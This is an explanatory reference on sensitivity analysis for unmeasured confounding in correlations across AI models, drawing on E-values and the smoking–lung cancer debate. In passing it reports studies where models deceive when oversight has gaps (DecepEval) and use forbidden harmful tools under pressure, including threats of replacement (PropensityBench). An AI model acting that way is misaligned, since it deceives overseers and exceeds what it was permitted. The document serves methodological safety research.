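# Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding in cross-model AI safety correlations

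## Correlations across models and how a hidden cause can produce them

A cross-model correlation is an association between two properties of AI models, computed with each model as one data point. For example, a researcher might record the size of thirty language models and how often each lies in a test, and find that the larger ones lie more. Many findings in AI safety have this form. The larger models may lie more because they are larger, but a common cause of size and lying, such as the company that built the models, could also produce the correlation. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem because they cannot randomly assign people to smoke. They address it partly through sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to change a conclusion.

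Researchers usually report one of two coefficients. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks instead of values, so it reaches 1 whenever one property always rises with the other, even if the relation is curved.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard tests with a score), some of capability and some of safety, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. The models came from only 31 families, groups that share a developer and usually a base model, data or methods. Models in the same family tend to score alike, so these 53 carry less information than 53 unrelated models would. Desai and colleagues therefore computed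 their confidence intervals by resampling whole families. This gives a fairer picture of the uncertainty but doesn't reduce bias, because a common cause that raises the estimate also raises it in the resampled data.

### Why researchers compare finished models

Researchers could avoid this problem by training the same model at several sizes, on the same data and with the same methods, and measuring how often each version lies. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that most researchers lack the computing power for this, and that developers of open models typically offer only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable trend. They instead used about 100 models that were already public.

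They also had to deal with the differences between families. Within a family, a summary score of capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of arithmetic spent on training (R² above 0.9). Across families the lines differed, and so Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own slope and intercept:

capability ≈ θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

The subscript f denotes the model family. Two models with equal compute can differ in capability for reasons unrelated to compute. A study that pools models from many families and leaves out f attributes some of those differences to scale.

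### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In causal language, the supposed cause is the exposure and the supposed effect is the outcome. If the question is whether size makes models lie, size is the exposure and the lying rate is the outcome. Another variable can be related to these two in several ways. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ones with medical examples.

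A confounder is a common cause of exposure and outcome. Age raises both the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the risk of death, so it distorts estimates of how much the disease raises mortality. Similarly, an AI developer might build large models and also train them in a way that encourages lying. To estimate the effect of size on lying, a researcher should adjust for the developer, for instance by comparing only models from the same one.

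A mediator lies on the causal path from exposure to outcome. For example, poverty affects diet, which in turn affects the heart. Similarly, a larger model may be better at guessing what a user hopes to hear, and this skill may raise its lying rate. If so, comparing only models with equal skill removes part of the effect of size on lying.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it creates an association between them. Selecting a sample based on a collider does the same, and this is more worrying for AI because outsiders mostly test models that a developer chose to release. Suppose a lab trains four models, one for each combination of capable or weak and honest or dishonest, so that capability and honesty are uncorrelated. The lab releases all but the weak, dishonest model, because nobody would want it. One of the two capable models released is honest, and so is the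 only weak one, so the correlation between capability and honesty among the released models is −0.5.

### Two labs, six models

The simplest case of confounding needs six invented models. Lab A has models of size 1, 2 and 3, and each lies 10% of the time. Lab B has models of size 4, 5 and 6, and each lies 30% of the time. The last row of the table gives a variant of the example.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
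| Lab | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Lying rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Lying rate, variant | 30% | 35% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 25% |

The mean size is 3.5 and the mean lying rate is 20%. Multiplying each model's deviation from the mean size by its deviation from the mean lying rate, then summing the products, gives 90. Pearson's coefficient divides this sum by the square root of 17.5 × 600 (the summed squared deviations for size and for lying), which is about 102.5, giving 0.88. Spearman's coefficient is also 0.88. A straight line fitted to the six points rises by 5.1 percentage points of lying per unit of size. However, size has no relation to lying within either lab A or lab B, so adjusting for the lab reduces the slope to zero.

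Confounding can also hide a real effect. In the variant, lying rises by 5 points with each unit of size within both labs, but lab B, which has the larger models, starts from a lower level. The correlation across all six models is −0.54, which on its own would suggest that larger models lie less.

Real collections of models have the same structure. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and measured how far each model's answers departed from the other models' answers. Size, lab and post-training varied together in the collection. Parikh noted that pooling the families could create a trend over time if the newer releases came from labs whose models gave more common answers, and so looked at release order within each lineage. Across 58 models from six providers, newer models did give more common answers, with a correlation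 of −0.27 between release order and unusualness. But this trend disappeared once Parikh controlled for a second confounder, each model's tier in its provider's range.

### Post-training as confounder or mediator

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. This second stage turns the model into an assistant and includes much of its safety training. Post-training can either confound or mediate a correlation between model size and lying, depending on why large models receive the post-training they do.

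Suppose that lab B, in the first example with six models, has more money and so builds larger models. For unrelated reasons, it also prefers a post-training method that rewards pleasing answers. A model of size 1 from lab B would also lie 30% of the time. Post-training is then part of the confounding, and the adjusted slope of zero is correct.

Suppose instead that both labs use the pleasing method on any model of size 4 or more, because models that large will go to paying customers. Lab A would have used it too if it had built a model that large. Size then causes lying through its effect on post-training. The six data points are the same, and adjusting for post-training still brings the slope to zero. That zero describes the effect of size when post-training stays the same, but not what happens to lying when a lab builds a larger model. The effect could also have the opposite sign. If developers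 give their largest models more safety training because they are large, adjusting for that training removes a real benefit of size.

No statistical test can show which of these histories is correct. Schuler and colleagues stress that the researcher has to assign a variable its role beforehand, from knowledge of the subject. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, gives a medical example using data on 3,013 people in England. Those who met the recommended level of physical activity had lower long-term blood sugar, by 2.7 mmol/mol. Adjusting for age, sex and education, all plausible confounders, reduced the difference to 1.7, and adding obesity reduced it to 1.5. The last figure is the better estimate if obesity makes people less active, but it understates the effect of activity if inactivity makes people obese. Ho notes that a smaller estimate after adding a variable to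 the model is no evidence of which role the variable plays.

Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, call this the "confounder-mediator dilemma" and pass on the advice to report the result both with and without the adjustment. For AI models, it is sometimes better to adjust for the developer instead, by comparing models within each lab. A lab can have its own style of post-training and also vary it with model size, which makes post-training both a confounder and a mediator. Comparing models within each lab removes differences in style between labs but keeps any effect that size has through post-training. The sample is much smaller, however, often two or three models per lab.

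### Candidate hidden factors

The developer is the obvious candidate for a hidden cause. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine frontier models on tasks that encouraged deception, for example by offering a reward or leaving a gap in oversight. On coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived in 68% and 64% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Terra and GPT 5.6-Sol did so in 27% and 32%, although Claude and GPT models had similar coding ability. Xu and colleagues suggest that closely related models share training choices. The developer is only a rough proxy for those choices, however, since Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 deceived in 28% of the coding cases, much closer to the rates for OpenAI's models than to those for the other two Claude models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety tests, also reports that developers differ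 in safety at similar levels of capability.

Pretraining data is another possible hidden cause. The model families that Ruan and colleagues compared include some trained on synthetic text and some trained specifically on code, and a developer that changes its data may change capability and safety together. But models that share a pretraining run may also resemble each other in ways that no description of the data recipe would predict. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that would be impractical with large models. They trained 150 models of a billion parameters each, using 25 recipes for pretraining data, three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds, and recorded which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) worked on each model. Success rates across the prompts correlated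 at 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models with the same data but different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 for models with different data. Most of the drop came from changing the run, and changing the data added little. The result concerns which prompts succeed, not how many, and it comes from small models.

Post-training can vary independently of both. Models with light post-training or an added persona gave the most unusual answers in the one-word census, while the major labs' heavily post-trained assistants gave the most common ones.

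Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, found that release date alone explained 35% of the variance between systems on eight recent benchmarks. The date is a proxy for everything that changes from year to year, including scale, data, methods and safety practices, rather than a cause itself. Two properties that have both drifted over time will correlate across models even if neither affects the other. Adjusting for the date is still useful, since adjusting for a proxy of an unmeasured common cause can remove some of the bias.

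Finally, developers differ in how much they train their models for the tests. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) compared 27 released models with a common baseline. Their average extra gain was 6.9 points on seven benchmarks where at least a fifth of the test items shared a 13-word sequence with a public training corpus, and 5.0 points on the other benchmarks. The gap is modest, and the seven benchmarks may differ from the rest in other ways. But a developer that prepares its models for capability tests may well prepare them for safety tests too, which would raise both scores without any causal link between capability and safety.

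These factors overlap heavily. The nine models in *DecepEval* come from five developers. Even if those developers published their training recipes, a regression on nine data points could not separate five hidden factors.

### What a sensitivity analysis can establish

When researchers cannot measure a confounder, they can still calculate how strong it would have to be. With correlations the arithmetic is short. Let r be the correlation between exposure and outcome, a the correlation of a hidden factor with the exposure, and b its correlation with the outcome. With all variables on a standard scale, the slope after adjustment for the hidden factor is

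(r − ab) / (1 − a²)

and this is zero when ab equals r. In the two-lab example r is 0.88. The lab correlates at 0.88 with size and at 1 with lying, so it accounts for the whole association. A factor related equally strongly to both would need a correlation of 0.94 with each. If r were only 0.3, a correlation of 0.55 with each would be enough.

Whether such a factor is plausible is a separate judgement, which is easier to make by comparison with a measured factor. In the data of Shan and colleagues, release date explains 35% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. By this reference's calculation, a hidden factor correlated that strongly with both exposure and outcome would explain away a cross-model correlation of 0.35, but not one of 0.88.

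Epidemiologists use the E-value to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a risk ratio, and social scientists use the robustness value to do the same for a regression estimate. No published study appears to have applied either to a cross-model safety correlation. The nearest work, *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), instead examines how well language models calculate and interpret E-values for people who do causal research.

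A sensitivity analysis does not identify a confounder or show that one exists. If a single lab had trained all six models identically except for size and measured the same lying rates, the calculation would again give 0.94, even though there would be no confounder. A high threshold also does not prove that the correlation is causal, since some unmeasured factor may be that strong, and the formula above does not account for chance or for the selection of which models are made public. This is why VanderWeele and Mathur, in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, ask researchers to name the specific confounders they have in mind and to compare the required strength with measured associations.

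## Safety benchmark scores and general capability

If more capable models also score better on a safety test, a developer can raise its safety score without doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, and the paper recommends reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. The models it tested are long out of date, but researchers still use its method and data. The paper uses correlations to support claims about what developers can achieve, and a hidden confounder could undermine only some of those claims.

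### How the study measured capability

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

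They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights make up the first principal component, and a model's capability score is its own weighted sum:

capability of model i = w₁B_i1 + w₂B_i2 + … + w₁₂B_i12

B_ij is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j. The single number for each model captured 70.8% of the variance in the table. It ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the smallest model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

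Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after reversing the scores on some benchmarks so that higher always meant safer. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate. They give correlations as percentages, so 78.7% is a coefficient of 0.787.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
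|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a language model rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
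| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability.

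The 40% line is a convention, and 26 models are too few to place a benchmark firmly on either side of it. By this reference's calculation, a measured correlation of 40% across 26 unrelated models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 70%. The classification also depends on the correlation's sign. WMDP has the strongest correlation in the table, −87.5%, but counts as safe from safetywashing because more capable models score worse on it. A causal analysis needs to explain that correlation as much as a positive one of the same size.

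### Three readings of one correlation

The 78.7% correlation for MT-Bench can be read descriptively, predictively or causally. The descriptive claim is that the more capable of these 26 models scored higher. The predictive claim is that the same will be true of the next models, and the causal claim is that making a model more capable would raise its score. Ren and colleagues make all three kinds of claim. They report the correlations, they expect highly correlated safety properties to improve in more capable models, and they write that developers can raise many safety scores "simply by increasing the capabilities of the model".

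The charge of safetywashing depends on the claim that capability itself raises safety scores, which confounding could undermine. Suppose the developers with the most capable models also do the most safety training. Capability and safety scores would then correlate even if capability had no effect on safety, and a developer that only scaled up its models would not improve their safety scores. The high correlation would reflect real safety work, which is the opposite of what Ren and colleagues infer from it.

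Their data do not rule this out. The 26 models come from eight developers, and in 278 of the 325 pairs of models, the two are from different developers. Among models with seven or eight billion parameters, capability scores ranged from −3.69 for Falcon 7B to 1.10 for Llama-3 8B. The correlations with compute do not resolve the question, because a rich developer can buy both more compute and more post-training.

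The formula for the adjusted slope gives an idea of how strong the hidden factor would have to be to explain away each result. By this reference's calculation, which treats ranks as ordinary values, a factor equally related to capability and to the safety score would need a correlation with each of 0.89 for MT-Bench, 0.79 for Chatbot Arena and 0.58 for Discrim-Eval. In the data of Shan and colleagues, release date had a correlation of 0.59 with benchmark scores. A hidden factor with that correlation to both capability and the safety score would reduce the slope for MT-Bench only from 0.79 to 0.67, but would reduce the slope for Discrim-Eval to about zero.

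Ren and colleagues also partially checked one possible confounder, post-training, by repeating the analysis with 27 base models, which have only been pretrained. The correlation for sycophancy was −65.6%, almost the same as for the chat models. Differences in post-training cannot have produced this figure, though differences in pretraining data could have. For MT-Bench, the correlation fell to 64.2%, so post-training may account for part of the higher figure among chat models.

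Some safety scores include capability by definition, so no confounder is needed to explain why they correlate with it. One example is the Brier score, which researchers use to measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Because of that second term, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across the chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of the calibration error alone.

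The predictive reading can hold even when the correlation is confounded. If rich developers keep building the most capable models and doing the most safety training, capability will keep predicting safety scores, whether or not it causes them. The prediction fails when training recipes change. For instance, if the leading developers began to train their models hard against sycophancy, the correlation of −66.8% could disappear within a generation of models, even if the effect of capability itself stayed the same.

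Later evidence on prediction is mixed. Among the 53 models that Desai and colleagues studied, ethics benchmarks still correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. The study's main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. But in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between capability and misalignment weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 to 40 models, although the uncertainty was wide.

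The descriptive reading makes no claim about causes, so a confounder cannot refute it, but the correlation depends on how researchers measure safety. TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability at 81.2% when models chose from a list of answers. When models answered freely and a judge assessed only whether the answers were true, the correlation was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative, which excludes replies such as "I have no comment" that are never false. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was −37.3% for questions whose text leaves the answer open and 76.8% for questions whose text settles it.

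Desai and colleagues found a similar problem in their larger collection. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks. Whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted their correlation better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

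The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. All 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* have downloadable weights, and eight are versions of Qwen1.5 with between 0.5 and 110 billion parameters. Such a wide range of sizes tends to produce high correlations. A sample of only the leading models from one year could give much lower correlations, even if the underlying effect were the same.

### A correlation near zero

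A weak correlation may also need this scrutiny, even though there seems to be nothing to explain away. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) report one in *PropensityBench*. They gave models 979 tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources). Each task offered two tools that were supposed to do the same job. The instructions forbade one and described the harm it would cause, while the permitted tool always returned an error. Up to 12 messages then put the model under growing pressure, for example with a closer deadline or a threat to replace it. A model's propensity score is the share of runs in which it used the forbidden tool.

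The 12 models averaged 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sehwag and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Ren and colleagues had counted the same leaderboard as a safety benchmark, so its ratings are an outcome in their study but the exposure in Sehwag's.

Sehwag and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of about 0.10. They describe it in the text as a correlation between capability and safety, but the plot caption pairs capability with propensity, which would reverse the sign. They concluded that "more capable models are not inherently safer under pressure".

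This is true if it means that capability does not guarantee safety, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is highly rated but performed worst on safety. The correlation does not support the stronger reading, that capability has no effect on safety. With only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 0.64 by this reference's calculation, even if the models are treated as independent. A hidden factor could also mask a real effect, as in the variant of the two-lab example.

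For instance, capability may make models safer because a stronger model can better infer why a tool is forbidden, while some developers of highly capable models use post-training that pushes them to finish tasks by any means.

The factor would not have to be extreme. Take 0.10 as the correlation between capability and safety, and let the hidden factor correlate at 0.6 with capability and −0.4 with safety. The adjusted slope is then

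(0.10 + 0.24) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.53

which would be a substantial benefit. If the factor instead correlated at +0.4 with safety, the adjusted slope would be −0.22, and capability would make models less safe. These are this reference's own calculations with invented strengths for the factor. They show that a sensitivity analysis of a weak correlation has to begin with an effect large enough to matter, and then ask what could hide it.

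The developer is a plausible source of such masking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards can vary hugely in effectiveness between providers. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's four models used the forbidden tool in 26% of runs on average, and Google's three in 75%. By this reference's calculation, the developer accounts for 71% of the variance in the 12 scores, although assigning the scores to the five developers at random would account for about 36% on average.

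Four of the developers have both a larger and a smaller model in the study, which allows a comparison within each:

| Developer | Larger model | Propensity score | Smaller model | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 10.5% | o3-mini | 33.2% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 55.4% | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.9% | Qwen 3 8B | 75.2% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% |

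The larger model was safer in three of the four pairs, which is weak evidence that capability has a safety benefit masked by confounding. In Google's pair, the smaller model was safer, and Alibaba's two models belong to different generations, so they differ in training recipe as well as size.

### Safety is more than one outcome

MT-Bench and PropensityBench measure different things, but safety tests with more similar purposes can also give different results. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from *Safetywashing* and found that many of the benchmarks with little relation to capability also had little relation to each other, with the exception of the three jailbreak tests.

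Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined this with a larger sample of 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. It estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the difficulty of each question:

P(model m gives the safe answer to question j) = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

Here θ_m is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j measures how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from those below it. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

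Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this equation to each benchmark separately, which gave every model up to eight abilities. For the 134 models with complete data, they then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that could reproduce the correlations between the eight. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

- **Refusal strictness.** Models that refused harmful requests on HarmBench also did so on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89), but tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
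- **Truthfulness.** This factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01).
- **Contextual harm.** This factor combines AdvBench, a further set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions. It correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard at least two dimensions as well supported and the third as less certain. They describe the dimensions' names as summaries of which benchmarks group together. Another reason to doubt the third dimension is that it may partly reflect the scoring method. Its two benchmarks are the only ones of the eight scored by searching answers for fixed strings of text, and Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format makes benchmarks correlate.

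The factors are also patterns across models, so training recipes may have produced them. A developer that trains its models to refuse more readily will raise their HarmBench scores and lower their OR-Bench-Hard scores. If that developer's models are also unusually capable, its recipe will push the correlation between capability and safety up on HarmBench and down on OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging the two benchmarks can cancel out these distortions, along with any real effects of capability on either. Researchers therefore need to run a sensitivity analysis on one specific outcome, such as refusing harmful requests, and judge separately for each outcome which hidden factors could affect it.

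## Smoking, lung cancer and the E-value

Many safety tests have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a model deceives in the test. It is then natural to compare how often the outcome occurs in two groups, such as large and small models, instead of calculating a correlation. Sensitivity analysis for such comparisons dates to the 1950s argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's reply

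In 1958, Hammond and Horn reported on 187,783 men they followed for 44 months. Cigarette smokers had 10.73 times the non-smokers' risk of lung cancer. This figure is a risk ratio, the frequency of the outcome in the exposed group divided by its frequency in the unexposed group.

The statistician Ronald Fisher did not accept that the ratio showed an effect of smoking. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* quotes his view that smoking and lung cancer were "both influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype". A gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Nobody could measure such a gene at the time, so nobody could adjust for it.

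Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959. They granted that the gene might exist and worked out how common it would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. It would have to be "at least nine-fold more prevalent among cigarette smokers than among non-smokers" (quoted in Zhang and Small, 2026, *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*), which they considered implausible. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2023) calls their work the first formal sensitivity analysis.

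The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that smoking has no effect and that the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers. If people without the gene have a risk of one unit, the smokers' average risk is 1 + (g − 1)p₁, and the observed risk ratio is

RR = (1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀)

Without the leading 1 in its numerator and denominator, the fraction would equal p₁/p₀. Adding the same amount to both parts of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1, so RR is smaller than p₁/p₀. A gene that fully explains a ninefold risk must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, a requirement known as the Cornfield condition. Schlesselman later added a matching condition for the gene's effect on cancer: g must be at least as large as RR, because the numerator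 is at most g (when every smoker has the gene) and the denominator is at least 1.

A gene can meet both conditions and still be too weak to explain the association. Suppose it multiplies the risk by nine, and all smokers have it but only one non-smoker in nine does. If the risk without the gene is 1, the smokers' risk is 9 and the non-smokers' average risk is 1 + 8/9, or about 1.89. The resulting risk ratio is 4.8, about half the ratio the gene was supposed to explain.

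Fisher was partly right, because variants in a region of chromosome 15 affect both smoking and, separately, lung cancer. Among people who smoke the same amount, those with two copies of the risk variant have 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with none, according to Zhang and Small. By this report's calculation, smoking would still multiply the risk by about 6.3 (10.73 divided by 1.7) even if every smoker had two copies and every non-smoker had none.

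### The bias factor

Cornfield's argument covered one confounder with two levels, and only the case in which smoking has no effect at all. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, removed these restrictions. They describe a confounder by two risk ratios:

- RR_EU measures its link with the exposure. It is the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among the exposed than among the unexposed.
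- RR_UD measures its link with the outcome. It is the largest ratio between the outcome's frequencies at any two levels of the confounder, within either exposure group.

For Fisher's gene, RR_EU is p₁/p₀ and RR_UD is g. If these two are fixed, the formula for the observed risk ratio gives its highest value when p₁ is 1, so that every smoker has the gene and p₀ is 1/RR_EU. Substituting these values gives

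bias factor = RR_EU × RR_UD / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

A confounder of this strength cannot inflate the risk ratio by more than the bias factor. Ding and VanderWeele proved that this bound holds for any number of confounders with any number of levels, even if their effect differs between exposed and unexposed people. They expressed the distortion from any confounder as the distortion from one with only two levels, those with the highest and the lowest risk, so Fisher's two-form gene was already the worst case.

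Dividing the observed risk ratio by the bias factor gives the smallest effect that could remain. If the gene had a risk ratio of 10.73 with both smoking and cancer, the bias factor would be 5.63. Smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 1.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.42 to 2.55.

The bias factor is also more informative when the association is weak. Hammond and Horn found a risk ratio of only 1.7 for smoking and death from coronary artery disease. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) cites a survey in which bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers, which is enough to satisfy the Cornfield condition. But by this reference's calculation from the bias factor, bad temper would also have to triple the risk of coronary death to explain the association, and that is much harder to argue.

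### From two strengths to one number

A bound with two unknowns is awkward to report. If both risk ratios have the same value x, the bias factor is x²/(2x − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio gives the equation x² − 2RR·x + RR = 0, whose larger solution is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the name "E-value". The E stands for "evidence", and the measure is unrelated to the "e-values" of hypothesis testing. For a risk ratio below 1, one takes the inverse before calculating the E-value. An E-value of 1 means no confounding is needed to explain the association.

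The risk ratio of 10.73 between smoking and lung cancer has an E-value of 20.95. A confounder could explain the whole association if it had a risk ratio of 20.95 with both smoking and lung cancer, or if one of these risk ratios was smaller and the other was large enough to compensate. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also reporting the E-value of the confidence limit closest to 1, because a weaker confounder may be enough to make the result compatible with no effect. For smoking, this limit is 8.02 and its E-value is 15.52.

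Strong statistical significance does not imply a high E-value. In one published example, breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia (p < 0.001), and the E-value was 1.8. In another, women who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer. This association had a larger p-value (0.006) but also a larger E-value (3.4). A large sample makes it easier to detect a small difference, including one caused by confounding.

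### Twenty large models and twenty small ones

In an invented study of forty AI models, 12 of the 20 large models and 4 of the 20 small ones deceive in a test. The risk ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, and its E-value is 3 + √6 ≈ 5.45.

The confidence interval is wide because there are only forty models. The standard error of the risk ratio's logarithm is

√(1/12 − 1/20 + 1/4 − 1/20) = 0.48

This gives a 95% interval from 1.16 to 7.73. The E-value of the lower limit is only 1.60, so a training choice 1.6 times as common among the large models that made deception 1.6 times as likely could lower that limit to 1. The calculation also treats the forty models as independent, but models from the same lab are not independent.

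A confounder that explains the entire difference is easy to construct. Suppose that 60% of models trained with some recipe deceive, against 10% of other models, whatever their size, and that developers used the recipe for all 20 large models and 4 of the 20 small ones. The expected number of deceivers is then 12 among the large models and 4 among the small ones (2.4 from the four trained with the recipe and 1.6 from the other sixteen). The recipe is five times as common among large models and makes deception six times as likely, which gives a bias factor of exactly 3.

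A later trial did not support a medical finding with similar numbers. Zhang and Small describe research from 1987 in which medium caffeine intake during pregnancy was associated with 2.3 times the risk of low birth weight, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.2. The E-values, calculated for this report, are 4.0 for the estimate and 1.4 for the lower limit. The 1987 researchers had adjusted for smoking, alcohol and several other factors. The later trial randomly assigned pregnant coffee drinkers to decaffeinated or ordinary coffee and found no effect on birth weight.

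Unlike lung cancer, deception is common in the invented study, and this affects the E-value in two ways. First, the E-value depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Honesty has a frequency of 40% among the large models and 80% among the small ones, which gives a risk ratio of 0.5, or 2 after inversion. The E-value therefore falls from 5.45 to 3.41, although the data are the same. Both E-values are correct, but a confounder's strength must be stated for the same outcome as the E-value. Second, the odds ratio is no longer close to the risk ratio. The odds ratio here is 6, and using it in the formula would give an E-value of 11.5. Ding and VanderWeele apply their results to odds ratios from logistic regression only if the outcome is rare.

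### Cut-offs and continuous outcomes

Model size is a continuous quantity, and the division into large and small is the researcher's choice. Suppose that the forty models fall into four groups of ten by size, and that 1, 3, 5 and 7 of them deceive, from the smallest group to the largest. The totals are still 4 and 12, but other comparisons are possible:

| Comparison | Deception rates | Risk ratio | E-value | E-value of the lower limit |
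|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger 20 against smaller 20 | 60% and 20% | 3.0 | 5.45 | 1.60 |
| Largest 10 against the other 30 | 70% and 30% | 2.3 | 4.10 | 1.64 |
| The other 30 against the smallest 10 | 50% and 10% | 5.0 | 9.47 | 1 |
| Largest 10 against smallest 10 | 70% and 10% | 7.0 | 13.48 | 1.26 |

The E-value ranges from 4 to 13 depending on the comparison, even though the models are the same. A researcher who tries several comparisons and reports only the one with the highest E-value can make the finding look far more robust than it is. The last column offers some protection, since the comparisons with the highest risk ratios also have few models or few deceivers on one side.

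Splitting models by size also discards information, because it treats a model just above the cut-off like the largest model in the sample. If the logarithm of size follows a bell curve and deception rises slowly with it, a split at the median loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the models. The alternative is to keep size continuous in a regression and use the robustness value, a similar threshold on the scale of explained variance.

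The outcome may be continuous too, such as the percentage of prompts on which each model lies. The usual approach starts from d, the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation, and converts it to an approximate risk ratio:

RR ≈ exp(0.91 d)

The number 0.91 comes from two approximations. If a cut-off splits the continuous outcome into yes and no, a difference of d corresponds to an odds ratio of about exp(1.81 d). When the outcome is common, the risk ratio is roughly the square root of the odds ratio, which halves the exponent to about 0.91 d.

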